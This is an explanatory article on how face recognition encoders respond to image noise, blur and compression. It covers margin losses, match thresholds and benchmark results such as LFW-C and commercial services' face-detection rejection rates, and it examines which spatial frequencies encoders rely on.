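# Robustness of face recognition and identity encoders to noise, blur and compression

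## What is a face identity encoder, and what counts as an image corruption?

A face identity encoder is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, which ideally depends only on who the person is. Embeddings of the same person should be close together, and embeddings of different people should be far apart. Almost all current face recognition works by comparing embeddings in this way. Older systems compared hand-designed features, at first the distances between facial landmarks. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated system in 1973. In the 2010s, neural networks began to learn the features from large sets of labelled photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports accuracy above 99% in many cases on standard high-quality test sets, and describes how research has shifted towards low-quality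 images.

Phones use encoders to recognise their owners, airports use them to check travellers, and police use them to search stored photographs for a face from a surveillance camera. Image quality varies a great deal between these uses. A phone's owner holds the camera at arm's length and can try again, while a suspect on a shop camera may be a few dozen pixels wide, blurred and heavily compressed, and nobody can retake the picture. Mistakes in police searches can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026, although poor image quality is only one possible cause of a false match. Image generators also use encoders, with the embedding specifying whose face to draw.

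### From photograph to match score

When a border gate photographs a traveller, a detector first finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the image until the landmarks fall on standard positions, and cuts out a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, now a common size. With three colour values per pixel, such a crop holds 37,632 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 512, called an embedding. The embedding retains enough information that Deng and colleagues could generate a plausible face of the same person from it by working backwards through the trained network.

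The system then divides the embedding by its own length, so that only its direction remains, and compares it with the embedding of the passport photograph. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular (the standard deviation of their cosine is about 0.04). Even a moderate similarity such as 0.4 is therefore strong evidence that two images show the same person, if the encoder spreads different people over all directions.

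Corruption can make face recognition fail before the image reaches the encoder. When Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, added light Gaussian noise to face photographs, a commercial service run by Tencent failed to detect a face in 48.9% of them. In their main tests, on 19 open models, they aligned the clean photographs before corrupting the crops. This isolates the encoder but leaves out the detection and alignment failures that a working system would add.

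### How the encoder learns

Training starts from an ordinary classification task. The network receives millions of photographs, in one of Deng and colleagues' training sets 12 million pictures of 493,000 people, and has to assign each one to the right person. Every person has a learned direction in the embedding space, the class centre. Plain classification requires only that a photograph lie nearer to its own centre than to any other, so the clusters of two similar people may touch. A margin loss is stricter. ArcFace adds a fixed angle $m$ to the angle $\theta_y$ between an embedding and its correct centre, and computes the loss as if the embedding lay that much further away:

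$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The $\theta_j$ are the angles to other people's centres, $s=64$ is a scaling constant, and the margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Adding the margin to an embedding 30 degrees from its centre, roughly where training ends, raises the angle to 59 degrees and lowers the cosine from 0.87 to 0.52. To reduce the loss, the network has to move the embeddings of each person's photographs closer together and keep different people's embeddings apart. Later losses vary the margin; AdaFace, for example, adapts it to image quality.

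After training, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings. The system can then compare people who were absent from the training data, since it needs only their embeddings. This works to the extent that the features separating the training identities also separate strangers, which they largely do. On IJB-C, a test set of 3,531 people in still images and video frames, the best ArcFace model accepted 97.27% of genuine pairs while accepting one impostor pair in 10,000. But the loss has no term that ties a clean photograph to a noisy copy of itself, so any tolerance of corruption has to come from the variety of the training pictures or from the structure of the network.

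### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a decision once the operator fixes a threshold $T$. In the rule that Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, write down, a pair counts as the same person if its cosine similarity is at least $T$, and as two people otherwise. The rule can fail in two ways:

$$\text{FMR}(T)=P(\cos\theta\ge T\mid\text{impostor pair}),\qquad \text{FNMR}(T)=P(\cos\theta<T\mid\text{genuine pair})$$

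The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects. Raising $T$ lowers the first and raises the second. The value at which they meet is the equal error rate (EER), a convenient single figure for how well the scores separate, though security applications usually run at a far stricter setting. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a default FMR of one in a million in its running test of one-to-one algorithms. At that setting an algorithm from the company Iris ID had an FNMR of 0.0108 on border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It wrongly rejected about one genuine pair in 93, and ranked 112th among more than 350 entries. (Older papers know the test as FRVT; NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page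 explains that the institute has since split it into FRTE, for identity, and FATE, for image analysis.)

All this concerns one-to-one verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system checks the claim. In one-to-many identification, the system compares the probe image with every entry in a gallery, so false matches accumulate. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST border test with a gallery of 12.4 million. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of that gallery would return about twelve false matches. Identification at this scale therefore needs a much higher threshold, so a smaller drop in the genuine score, caused by a poor image, is enough for the system to miss the match.

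NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of search. Identification uses a threshold above zero, while investigation sets the threshold at zero and returns a list of the best-scoring candidates, however low their scores. A blurred probe will often produce no match when the threshold is high, but in an investigation it still produces a full list of candidates, all of whom may be the wrong people.

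Operators normally choose a threshold on reasonably clean images and keep it fixed. Suppose $T$ is 0.35, and a genuine pair scores 0.60 when both pictures are sharp but 0.30 when one is blurred. The system rejects the blurred pair, even if every impostor scores below 0.1 and a lower threshold would separate genuine pairs from impostors perfectly. If the corruption also pushes the embeddings of different people together, impostor scores rise and the FMR increases at the same threshold. An EER, or an accuracy figure computed with a refitted threshold, may not reflect either shift. Grm and colleagues, following the protocol of their test set, chose $T$ separately for each of ten subsets of the data. Their results therefore measure how well degraded scores still separate genuine pairs from impostors, more than how a system with a fixed threshold would perform.

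### The corruptions and their formulas

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of synthetic corruption, at five severities each, to photographs of everyday objects. It became the template for later collections of synthetic corruptions. Kang and colleagues extended the scheme to 20 types for faces. In the formulas below, $x$ is the clean value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $y$ is the corrupted value.

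Gaussian noise, typical of low light, adds an independent random number to every pixel value and clips the result to the permitted range:

$$y=\min(1,\max(0,\,x+n)),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Because pixel values are clipped, noise can only darken white pixels and lighten black ones, so strong noise also reduces contrast. At $\sigma=0.38$, the highest severity in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, white pixels average about 0.85 instead of 1.

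Shot noise arises because light comes in discrete photons. If a white pixel collects $\lambda$ photons on average, then

$$y=\min(1,\,K/\lambda),\qquad K\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda x)$$

Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$. Fewer photons mean more noise, and bright skin fluctuates more than dark hair in absolute terms.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which can result from bit errors, leaves most pixels untouched and destroys the rest:

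$$y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, an operation known as convolution. For a pixel at position $u$ and weights $k$ that sum to one,

$$y(u)=\sum_v k(v)\,x(u-v)$$

In Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance as $k(v)\propto e^{-\|v\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. Defocus spreads them over a disc, and motion blur spreads them along a line. In the simplest case of motion blur, the weights are equal over $L$ steps in the direction $d$ of the movement, so $y(u)=\frac1L\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}x(u-id)$.

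Downsampling by a factor $r$ keeps one value for each block of $r\times r$ pixels, for example their mean:

$$y(i,j)=\frac1{r^2}\sum_{a=0}^{r-1}\sum_{b=0}^{r-1}x(ri+a,\,rj+b)$$

An encoder requires a fixed input size, so software enlarges the small image again, but this does not restore the lost detail. JPEG compression describes each 8-by-8-pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, more coarsely at lower quality settings.

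Authors who use the same name for a corruption often mean quite different strengths:

| Corruption | Grm and colleagues, mildest to strongest | Kang and colleagues, mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ on a 0–1 scale | 0.08 to 0.78 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Shot noise, $\lambda$ | – | 60 to 3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, share of pixels | 2% to 50% | 0.01% to 0.5% |
| Blur, in pixels | Gaussian, $\sigma$ 2 to 20 | defocus, radius 3 to 10 |
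| Resolution kept by pixelation | – | 60% to 25% |
| JPEG quality setting | 40 to 1 | 25 to 7 |

The strongest salt-and-pepper noise in one benchmark is a quarter of the weakest in the other. The noise level behind a severity number can also depend on image size. In the YAMLE software library's version of the ImageNet-C code, severity 5 of Gaussian noise means $\sigma=0.10$ for images up to 32 pixels wide and 0.38 for images of 65 pixels or more. A reader can learn little from a result such as "accuracy fell by ten points at severity 3" without knowing the parameter used. Hendrycks and Dietterich also stored their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images contain some compression as well.

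### Spatial frequency

Any photograph is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes, in many widths, directions and strengths. For a face, the spatial frequency of a pattern can be given in cycles per face width, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit across the face. At four cycles per face width, each stripe is a little narrower than an eye, and at forty, each is about as fine as a wrinkle. Coarse patterns, which have low spatial frequency, carry the broad layout of light and shade, such as the eye sockets, the shadow of the nose and the line of the jaw. Fine patterns, which have high spatial frequency, carry eyelashes, skin texture and the sharpness of edges.

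One cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so a face that fills a 112-pixel crop can hold at most 56 cycles per face width. Shrinking the crop to a quarter of its width, the harshest pixelation in the table, lowers the limit to 14. Gaussian blur fades patterns progressively as they get finer, with no sharp limit. With $\sigma=2$ pixels on the full crop, an 8-cycle pattern keeps 67% of its contrast, a 16-cycle pattern keeps 20%, and a 32-cycle pattern keeps less than 0.2%. Independent pixel noise adds random variation to all of these patterns without removing any.

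### What does not count as a corruption

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image that somebody has computed in order to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $\ell$, they compare

$$\mathbb E_{c}\big[P(f(c(x))=\ell)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le b}P(f(x+\delta)=\ell)$$

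On the left, $c$ is a corruption drawn in proportion to how often it occurs. On the right, $\delta$ is the most harmful change within a small size limit $b$, and finding it usually requires a search against the network itself. In face verification, the decision "same person" replaces the label. An encoder that handles heavy grain well may still fail on an adversarial pattern too faint for a person to notice, so good results on corruptions don't show that it can resist an attacker.

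*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that leave its semantic content intact. This definition works for faces only up to a point. A heavily blurred photograph still shows the same person, but the pixels may no longer contain enough information to identify them, and then even a perfect encoder would fail.

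Ageing, a turned head or a new expression changes the face in front of the camera, but the image itself may be flawless. Kang and colleagues test these appearance variations separately from corruptions because models with higher accuracy on clean images tended to be more robust to appearance variations, whereas clean accuracy did not predict robustness to corruptions. The distinction is partly a convention, since they class random blobs that cover part of the face as a corruption and accessories that cover it as an appearance variation.

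In this literature, "noise" can also mean wrong identity labels in the training data, which can mislead anyone searching for work on image noise. Deng and colleagues use "massive real-world noise" to mean photographs labelled with the wrong person's name. An estimated 47% to 54% of the images in one of their web-collected training sets were mislabelled. Giving each person three centres instead of one, so that mislabelled images could cluster around a separate centre, raised the share of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C from 90.27% to 93.72%. This gain measures tolerance of mislabelled training images, which may be perfectly sharp.

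## How much accuracy do face recognition systems lose under corruption?

Strong noise or heavy defocus can reduce an encoder that makes almost no mistakes on clean photographs to little better than guessing, while harsh JPEG compression usually costs it only a point or two. Most of the evidence comes from one test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which contains 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. The standard test uses 6,000 pairs of them, half genuine and half impostor, so guessing scores 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates:

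$$\text{Acc}=1-\tfrac12(\text{FMR}+\text{FNMR})$$

An accuracy of 88% on LFW means that the FMR and the FNMR add up to 24%. LFW has only 3,000 impostor pairs, too few to measure the very low FMRs that security systems require. LFW figures can show which corruptions reduce accuracy most, and for which encoders, but an operator can't use them to predict how many travellers a border gate will turn away.

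### The studies of 2016 and 2017

Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) ran an early systematic test of identification in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* Their gallery held one photograph each of 4,249 people from LFW, and they searched it with 3,143 other photographs of people in the gallery (the probes). They degraded only the probes. Because every probe had a correct match in the gallery, the test needed no threshold, and the score was the share of probes whose best match was the right person. On clean probes, the three networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-Face and AlexNet, scored 77.1%, 70.1% and 51.8% respectively.

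As the standard deviation of Gaussian noise rose to 50 on the 0–255 scale (about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale), the accuracy of all three networks fell below 6%, although Karahan and colleagues still found the people in the pictures easy to recognise. For one example face, the cosine similarity between the VGG-Face embeddings of the noisy probe and the clean gallery picture fell from 0.79 without noise to 0.62 at a standard deviation of 20 and 0.22 at 50. GoogLeNet, the most accurate network on clean probes, lost accuracy faster than VGG-Face as the noise increased. Blur also cut accuracy steeply, which Karahan and colleagues attribute to the loss of texture, while colour shifts did little harm. Covering part of the face could reduce accuracy as much as noise did. A dark rectangle over the eyes and eyebrows reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 6.8%, though it still identified 52.5% of people when everything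 below the nose was black.

Grm and colleagues tested verification instead. They trained four networks from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs, so differences in training data could not explain differences between the networks. They then degraded one photograph in each LFW pair and left the other clean. Strong noise, strong blur, missing pixels and changes in brightness reduced the accuracy of all four networks, from SqueezeNet with under 4 million parameters to VGG-Face with 117 million. Contrast changes and JPEG compression had little effect. These two studies appeared before margin losses became standard, so their absolute accuracies are out of date, but noise and blur still hurt later encoders more than compression does.

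### Twenty corruptions and nineteen encoders

Kang and colleagues tested many more models. Of the 19 open models, eight are published encoders, including the margin-loss encoders ArcFace and AdaFace. Six others share a loss function but differ in network structure, and five share a structure but differ in loss function. The researchers applied 20 corruptions to LFW at five severities each, producing 100 corrupted test sets called LFW-C. The corruptions cover lighting and weather, sensor faults such as defocus and pixelation, movement, "data and processing" (five kinds of noise plus JPEG compression), and occlusion.

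Grm and colleagues corrupted only one photograph of each pair. Kang and colleagues describe corrupting the entire LFW set and then running the usual test, which implies that both photographs in a pair carry the same corruption, though they never say so. When both images are noisy, each one lowers the similarity score of a genuine pair, and the shared corruption may also raise the scores of pairs showing different people. LFW-C may therefore be the wrong guide for a border gate, which compares a live picture with a clean passport photograph.

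The headline measure is the average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, $\text{Acc}_{\text{cor}}$. From it follows the relative corruption error (RCE), the share of the clean accuracy that a model loses. AdaFace scores 99.83% on clean pairs and averages 95.20% on LFW-C:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{99.83-95.20}{99.83}\approx 4.6\%$$

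RCE makes the loss look small. AdaFace's error rate rises from 0.17% to 4.80%, a factor of 28, and a model that guessed at random would have an RCE of only about 50%. The AdaFace figure is also uncertain. In Kang and colleagues' separate results for each severity, AdaFace's accuracy averages 96.8%, which would put its RCE at 3.1%. The averages for the other 18 models match across the two sets of results.

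Each range below runs from the least to the most accurate of the 19 models. On clean pairs, accuracy ranges from 98.2% to 99.8%.

| Corruption | Mean over five severities | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 59.5–88.9 | 77.0–99.5 | 50.5–79.3 |
| Shot noise | 70.2–93.0 | 89.0–99.7 | 51.9–82.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.1–93.2 | 92.7–99.7 | 52.0–81.2 |
| Defocus blur | 79.7–94.3 | 96.4–99.8 | 60.5–84.6 |
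| Low contrast | 83.8–99.1 | 97.4–99.8 | 50.3–98.4 |
| Motion blur | 87.7–96.4 | 97.3–99.8 | 75.1–91.8 |
| Pixelation | 94.4–99.8 | 98.2–99.8 | 86.9–99.8 |
| JPEG compression | 95.4–99.5 | 97.5–99.8 | 91.4–99.2 |

The better encoders lose little accuracy under mild corruption, and most of the loss comes at the highest severities. Averaged over all 20 corruption types, ArcFace scores 99.0%, 98.3%, 96.7%, 93.4% and 88.3% at severities 1 to 5. A mean over severities can therefore be a poor estimate of accuracy at any particular severity. It can also hide changes in ranking. Under Gaussian noise, AdaFace leads ArcFace at severity 3 (98.0% to 96.5%) but trails it at severity 5 (75.7% to 81.2%).

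Identification appears to lose much more accuracy than verification at a similar noise level. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 (severity 3), the 19 encoders still judge 71% to 98% of pairs correctly. Under slightly stronger noise, the strongest in the test by Karahan and colleagues, the 2016 networks identified fewer than 6% of people. Those networks were weaker encoders, but their task was also harder, because the correct gallery picture had to outscore 4,248 others.

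### Severity levels have no common scale

Such a table doesn't establish that salt-and-pepper noise is the worst corruption or JPEG the most benign, because a severity level is only a position in a list of five settings, and the settings for one corruption aren't matched to those for another. Kang and colleagues took most of their settings from existing software and adjusted the levels so that people could still recognise the faces. This loose criterion doesn't ensure that noise and blur at severity 3 are equally visible, destroy the same amount of information, or occur equally often in real cameras.

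Defocus and pixelation both remove fine detail, but defocus removes more of it at severity 5. On a 112-pixel crop, defocus at that severity erases patterns of about 7 cycles per face width and leaves finer ones with at most 13% of their contrast, while pixelation keeps patterns of up to 14 cycles. The best encoder scores 84.6% under this defocus and 99.8% under this pixelation, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of settings. Stronger pixelation would presumably reduce accuracy just as much.

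The salt-and-pepper noise settings that Kang and colleagues report, from 0.01% of pixels at severity 1 to 0.5% at severity 5, are doubtful. In a 112-pixel crop, which has 12,544 pixels, 0.01% is about one pixel. Changing one pixel is very unlikely to cause the drop reported at severity 1 for SphereFace, the weakest of the encoders, whose accuracy falls from 98.2% to 77.0%. The settings are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the noise affects between 1% and 50% of pixels.

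ArcFace drops below 90% accuracy at a noise level between 0.26 and 0.38, and at a defocus radius between 6 and 8 pixels. TopoFR, an encoder from 2024, drops below 90% at a noise level between 0.12 and 0.18, and in the same range of defocus radius. So TopoFR tolerates much less noise than ArcFace but about as much blur. Because these thresholds are in physical units, an engineer who knows the noise level of a particular camera can use them directly.

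The overall average also depends on which corruptions the designers included. Five of the 20 types are noise. Across all 20, ArcFace averages 95.2% and TopoFR 92.5%. Without the five noise types, TopoFR leads ArcFace by 96.1% to 95.8%. Both rankings are valid, but the second is more relevant to a buyer whose cameras produce blur and poor lighting.

The synthetic images may also differ from real photographs. Kang and colleagues compared the two for ageing, and four encoders scored 96.1% to 96.6% on artificially aged or rejuvenated faces and 94% to 97% on real photographs of young and old people. But ageing is an appearance variation, so these similar scores do not show whether synthetic defocus matches the blur from a badly focused lens.

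### Defocus can do as much damage as noise

Kang and colleagues conclude that noise is the main threat and that most models show "negligible degradation" under sensor corruptions, including defocus blur. They suggest that ordinary training photographs already contain some of these sensor faults. Their figures don't support the claim for defocus. AdaFace averages 87.3% under defocus and 87.7% under Gaussian noise, or 91.7% and 92.9% in the results by severity. ArcFace does considerably worse under defocus, with 88.3% against 93.2% under Gaussian noise. The mean over all 19 models is 86.9% for defocus and 83.6% for Gaussian noise, a difference of about three points.

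The grouping probably misled the researchers. Their sensor group combines defocus with colour shift and pixelation, which are nearly harmless at the chosen settings, so the group's average looks good. The claim that data and processing corruptions have an RCE above 20% has a similar problem. It holds for weak encoders such as SphereFace (about 24%), but the figure for ArcFace is about 5%.

A newer test points the other way from the claim. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, applied ten of the same corruptions to six sets of face pairs, using a larger version of TopoFR with 100 layers. At severity 5, defocus hurt more than Gaussian noise on every set:

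| Test set | Clean | Defocus, severity 1 → 5 | Gaussian noise, severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.8 | 99.6 → 73.0 | 99.5 → 76.6 |
| Korean celebrities, mostly over 70 | 99.2 | 97.3 → 64.2 | 98.2 → 64.7 |
| CFP-FP (frontal and profile views) | 98.2 | 95.4 → 58.3 | 96.6 → 64.9 |
| AgeDB-30 (large age gaps) | 98.1 | 96.2 → 54.5 | 97.1 → 61.4 |
| CALFW (large age gaps) | 96.1 | 95.2 → 60.4 | 95.6 → 61.3 |
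| CPLFW (differences in pose) | 92.9 | 90.5 → 56.4 | 90.9 → 58.7 |

Accuracy losses measured on LFW are likely to be too low for more varied photographs. LFW's genuine pairs are easy to match, so their similarity scores can fall a long way before they reach the threshold, whereas a pair taken thirty years apart may start close to it. Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to this margin. On the Korean set, accuracy is only 0.6 points lower than on LFW when the images are clean, but 12 points lower under the strongest Gaussian noise.

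The figures also depend on the pipeline. On LFW at severity 5, the 50-layer TopoFR tested by Kang and colleagues scored 62.5% under defocus and 58.5% under Gaussian noise. The 100-layer version scored 10 and 18 points higher and, unlike the 50-layer version, did better under noise than under defocus. Depth may explain part of the difference, but Seo and colleagues also used different software to find and align the faces, and neither study separates the two effects. Their averages over all ten corruptions are less reliable than the two columns above, because several values in the other columns repeat exactly from one test set to another, which looks like a copying error.

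### What makes one encoder sturdier than another?

Across the 19 models, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and average accuracy under corruption is 0.77. It is still 0.59 without SphereFace and CosFace, two old and weak encoders. Kang and colleagues nevertheless report that robustness to corruption is uncorrelated with clean accuracy, citing TopoFR, which scores 99.78% on clean pairs but only 92.5% on LFW-C.

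The claim is closer to the truth for noise alone. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under Gaussian noise is 0.54 across all 19 models and about 0.3 without the two weakest. For appearance variations such as age and pose it is 0.98, so the contrast Kang and colleagues draw between the two kinds of change is real, but a matter of degree. LFW is also too easy to measure clean accuracy finely. All but the two weakest models score between 99.1% and 99.8%, a difference of 44 pairs out of 6,000. Clean accuracy on a harder test might predict robustness better or worse than accuracy on LFW does.

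It is even harder to tell why some models are more robust than others. Kang and colleagues attribute ArcFace's strong results under noise to its angular margin. But they tested two models of almost the same size (43.8 and 43.6 million parameters), both trained with the ArcFace loss, and the results differed by 6 points under Gaussian noise (93.2% and 87.1%) and 14 points under salt-and-pepper noise (88.9% and 74.5%). The loss alone therefore cannot explain the better model's robustness. The two models have slightly different network structures, and their training may have differed in other ways.

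The five models with a common structure allow a fairer comparison. Under Gaussian noise they score as follows:

| Loss | Accuracy under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| AM-Softmax | 89.2% |
| CosFace | 88.7% |
| ArcFace | 87.1% |
| Plain softmax, no margin | 81.8% |
| SphereFace | 80.4% |

A margin may well help, although SphereFace also has one and ranks last. AM-Softmax and CosFace, which two groups published independently, are the same formula, which subtracts a fixed margin from the cosine. The two models score within half a point of each other under Gaussian noise, but 82.5% and 78.4% under salt-and-pepper noise. Training details can evidently shift a result by about four points even when the form of the loss is the same, so one trained model per loss is too few to distinguish losses with similar scores.

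Network size explains little of the difference in robustness. MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, averages 91.5% on LFW-C, and a ResNet50 with 40 million parameters and the same loss averages 91.2%. MobileNet, three times as large as MobileFace, averages 87.5%. FaceNet, a 2015 design, has a relatively low clean accuracy of 99.2% but withstands defocus better than any other model, with 84.6% at severity 5 against 74.9% for the runner-up. Kang and colleagues suspect that this is due to its triplet loss, which compares three images at a time. Their data can't confirm this, because FaceNet is the only model with that loss and also the only one with its network structure.

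The ranking of the models also depends on the test images. On corrupted CFP-FP, ElasticFace is the most accurate at severity 1 and AdaFace at severity 2 and above. On frames from YouTube videos, all the models are less accurate even without corruption, their accuracies differ more, and ArcFace performs best under noise.

### Faces that the system never finds

All these accuracies assume that the system has already located the face. To see what happens in complete systems, Kang and colleagues sent LFW-C to three Chinese commercial services, Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. The services accepted every clean pair. On corrupted ones, they often replied that they had detected no face. The rejection rates, averaged over five severities and in per cent, were:

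| Corruption | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 4.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Defocus blur | 9.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Low contrast | 35.0 | 17.9 | 4.6 |
| Random occlusion | 39.9 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0 | 71.8 | 48.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100.0 | 99.0 | 86.0 |

Noise harms these systems much more than blur does. A defocused face keeps a recognisable pattern of dark and light areas, and the detectors usually find it even when the encoder can no longer identify it. With noise, the detectors fail before the encoder does.

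To combine both stages, Kang and colleagues multiply the share of accepted comparisons by the accuracy on those accepted. For Tencent under Gaussian noise,

$$(1-0.4887)\times 0.9594\approx 0.4905$$

so the service returned a correct decision in 49% of cases. The result lies just below 50%, but this is no sign of guessing, because the calculation counts every rejection as an error. The Tencent service was right about 96% of the time whenever it answered.

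Kang and colleagues describe the rejection rate as a share of images, but accuracy is measured on pairs, so the multiplication is exact only if the rate is a share of pairs. If one undetected face is enough to reject a pair, and detection fails independently in the two photographs, a rejection rate of 48.9% for pairs corresponds to about 28% for single photographs. A single noisy photograph would then be rejected less often than the table suggests, though the rate would still be high.

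A service can achieve high accuracy on the pairs it accepts by refusing the difficult ones. Aliyun refused the most pairs and was right on 99.2% of the Gaussian noise pairs it accepted, compared with 95.9% for Tencent and 91.7% for iFLYTEK. Its overall average of 94.5% is lower than Tencent's 96.7% only because it includes a zero for salt-and-pepper noise, where Aliyun accepted no pairs. On the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun averages 99.2%. A service's accuracy on accepted pairs is also not comparable with the accuracy of an open encoder, which had to answer for every pair.

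The harm from a rejection depends on the application. If the system can ask for another picture, a rejection is much safer than a false match. In a surveillance recording, an undetected face is never included in the search. Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset when they scored the services, so a fixed threshold would probably give lower accuracy.

### Vision-language models as face matchers

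A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can compare two faces without a dedicated encoder. Kang and colleagues gave four such models pairs of faces with the 20 corruptions and prompted them to output 1 if the faces belonged to the same person and 0 if not. GPT-4o mini was correct in 98.98% of cases and Qwen-VL-Plus in 87.76%. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5, output 0 almost every time.

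GPT-4o mini scored higher than the LFW-C average of any of the 19 encoders, which Kang and colleagues call impressive, but the sample was probably tiny. Both models' percentages are exactly what a test of 98 pairs would give if GPT-4o mini made one error and Qwen-VL-Plus made twelve. One error in 98 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 94% and 99.8%, a range that includes the averages of several encoders. The result also depends on the mix of severities. AdaFace averages 99.8% at severity 1 and 90.6% at severity 5, so a sample with many mild corruptions would make any competent system look robust.

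LFW also consists of web photographs of public figures, whom a model trained on web data may recognise individually. Encoders trained on celebrity photographs could have a similar advantage. Comparing the two approaches would require a test on private individuals, with several thousand pairs and equal numbers at each severity. The test would preferably use current models, since all four of these date from 2024 or earlier. The models also answer only 1 or 0, so an operator cannot adjust a threshold to change either error rate.

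## Which spatial frequencies of a face do encoders rely on?

In tests on trained encoders, coarse and medium-scale patterns, up to roughly 28 cycles per face width, affect match scores most. Finer patterns matter less, although they also contain identity information. Three claims about a frequency band are easy to confuse, and each needs its own kind of experiment: that the band contains identity information, meaning some method could tell people apart from that band alone; that a trained encoder uses this information; and that noise in the band disturbs the encoder's output, which can happen even if the encoder doesn't use the band to recognise people.

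### Splitting a photograph into bands

The discrete Fourier transform calculates how strongly each striped pattern contributes to an image. For one colour channel $I$ of a crop $N$ pixels wide, the pattern with $k$ cycles across and $l$ cycles down has the coefficient

$$F(k,l)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{(x,y)} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(kx+ly)/N}$$

The sum runs over all pixel positions $(x,y)$. The spatial frequency of this pattern is $\sqrt{k^2+l^2}$ cycles per crop width, which is close to cycles per face width when the face nearly fills the crop. If the coefficients are laid out with those for the coarsest patterns in the centre, coefficients for patterns of similar frequency form a ring. To remove a frequency band, software sets the coefficients in one ring to zero and reverses the transform, which produces an image without those patterns.

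JPEG uses the discrete cosine transform to express each 8-by-8-pixel block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from uniform brightness to a fine chequerboard. The weights are called coefficients, and collecting the same coefficient from every block gives a small image, called a frequency channel, that still has the layout of the face.

### Removing one band at a time

Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, used the Fourier transform to find out which bands drive a particular match score. They first compute the cosine similarity of an unaltered pair of photographs. Then they remove one band from both photographs, run the encoder again and record how far the score has moved:

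$$h_B=\left|\cos\theta_{\text{unaltered}}-\cos\theta_{\text{without }B}\right|$$

They repeat this for every band and divide each result by the total, so the influences add up to one. They never remove the image's average brightness. A second version keeps the sign of the change to show whether removing a band raises or lowers the score.

Huber and Damer applied the method to LFW with two encoders, ElasticFace-Arc and CurricularFace, which share a 100-layer structure but differ in their loss. In the two genuine pairs they discuss in detail, the bands from 1 to 28 cycles had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had little. Removing a band lowered the score of these pairs. For impostor pairs, the low bands also had the most influence, but removing a band usually raised the score slightly. When they shrank the photographs to a quarter of their width and enlarged them again, the influence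 shifted further towards the low bands. This shift was unavoidable because shrinking leaves almost nothing above 14 cycles to remove.

In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) later averaged the same measure over 24,000 pairs and seven encoders, which gives better evidence of a general rule than a few example pairs. In all seven encoders, importance was highest at the lowest frequencies and fell as frequency rose. The exact profile varied somewhat between ethnic groups. These encoders were weaker than the best current ones, and the most accurate judged 94.0% of the pairs correctly.

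To check the method, Huber and Damer deleted frequency bands cumulatively, starting with the most influential for each pair. The EER rose faster than when they deleted bands in random order. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the ranking and the EER come from the same scores. A harder test would compare the ranking with a fixed order from coarse to fine, which would also raise the EER quickly if coarse bands matter most in nearly every pair.

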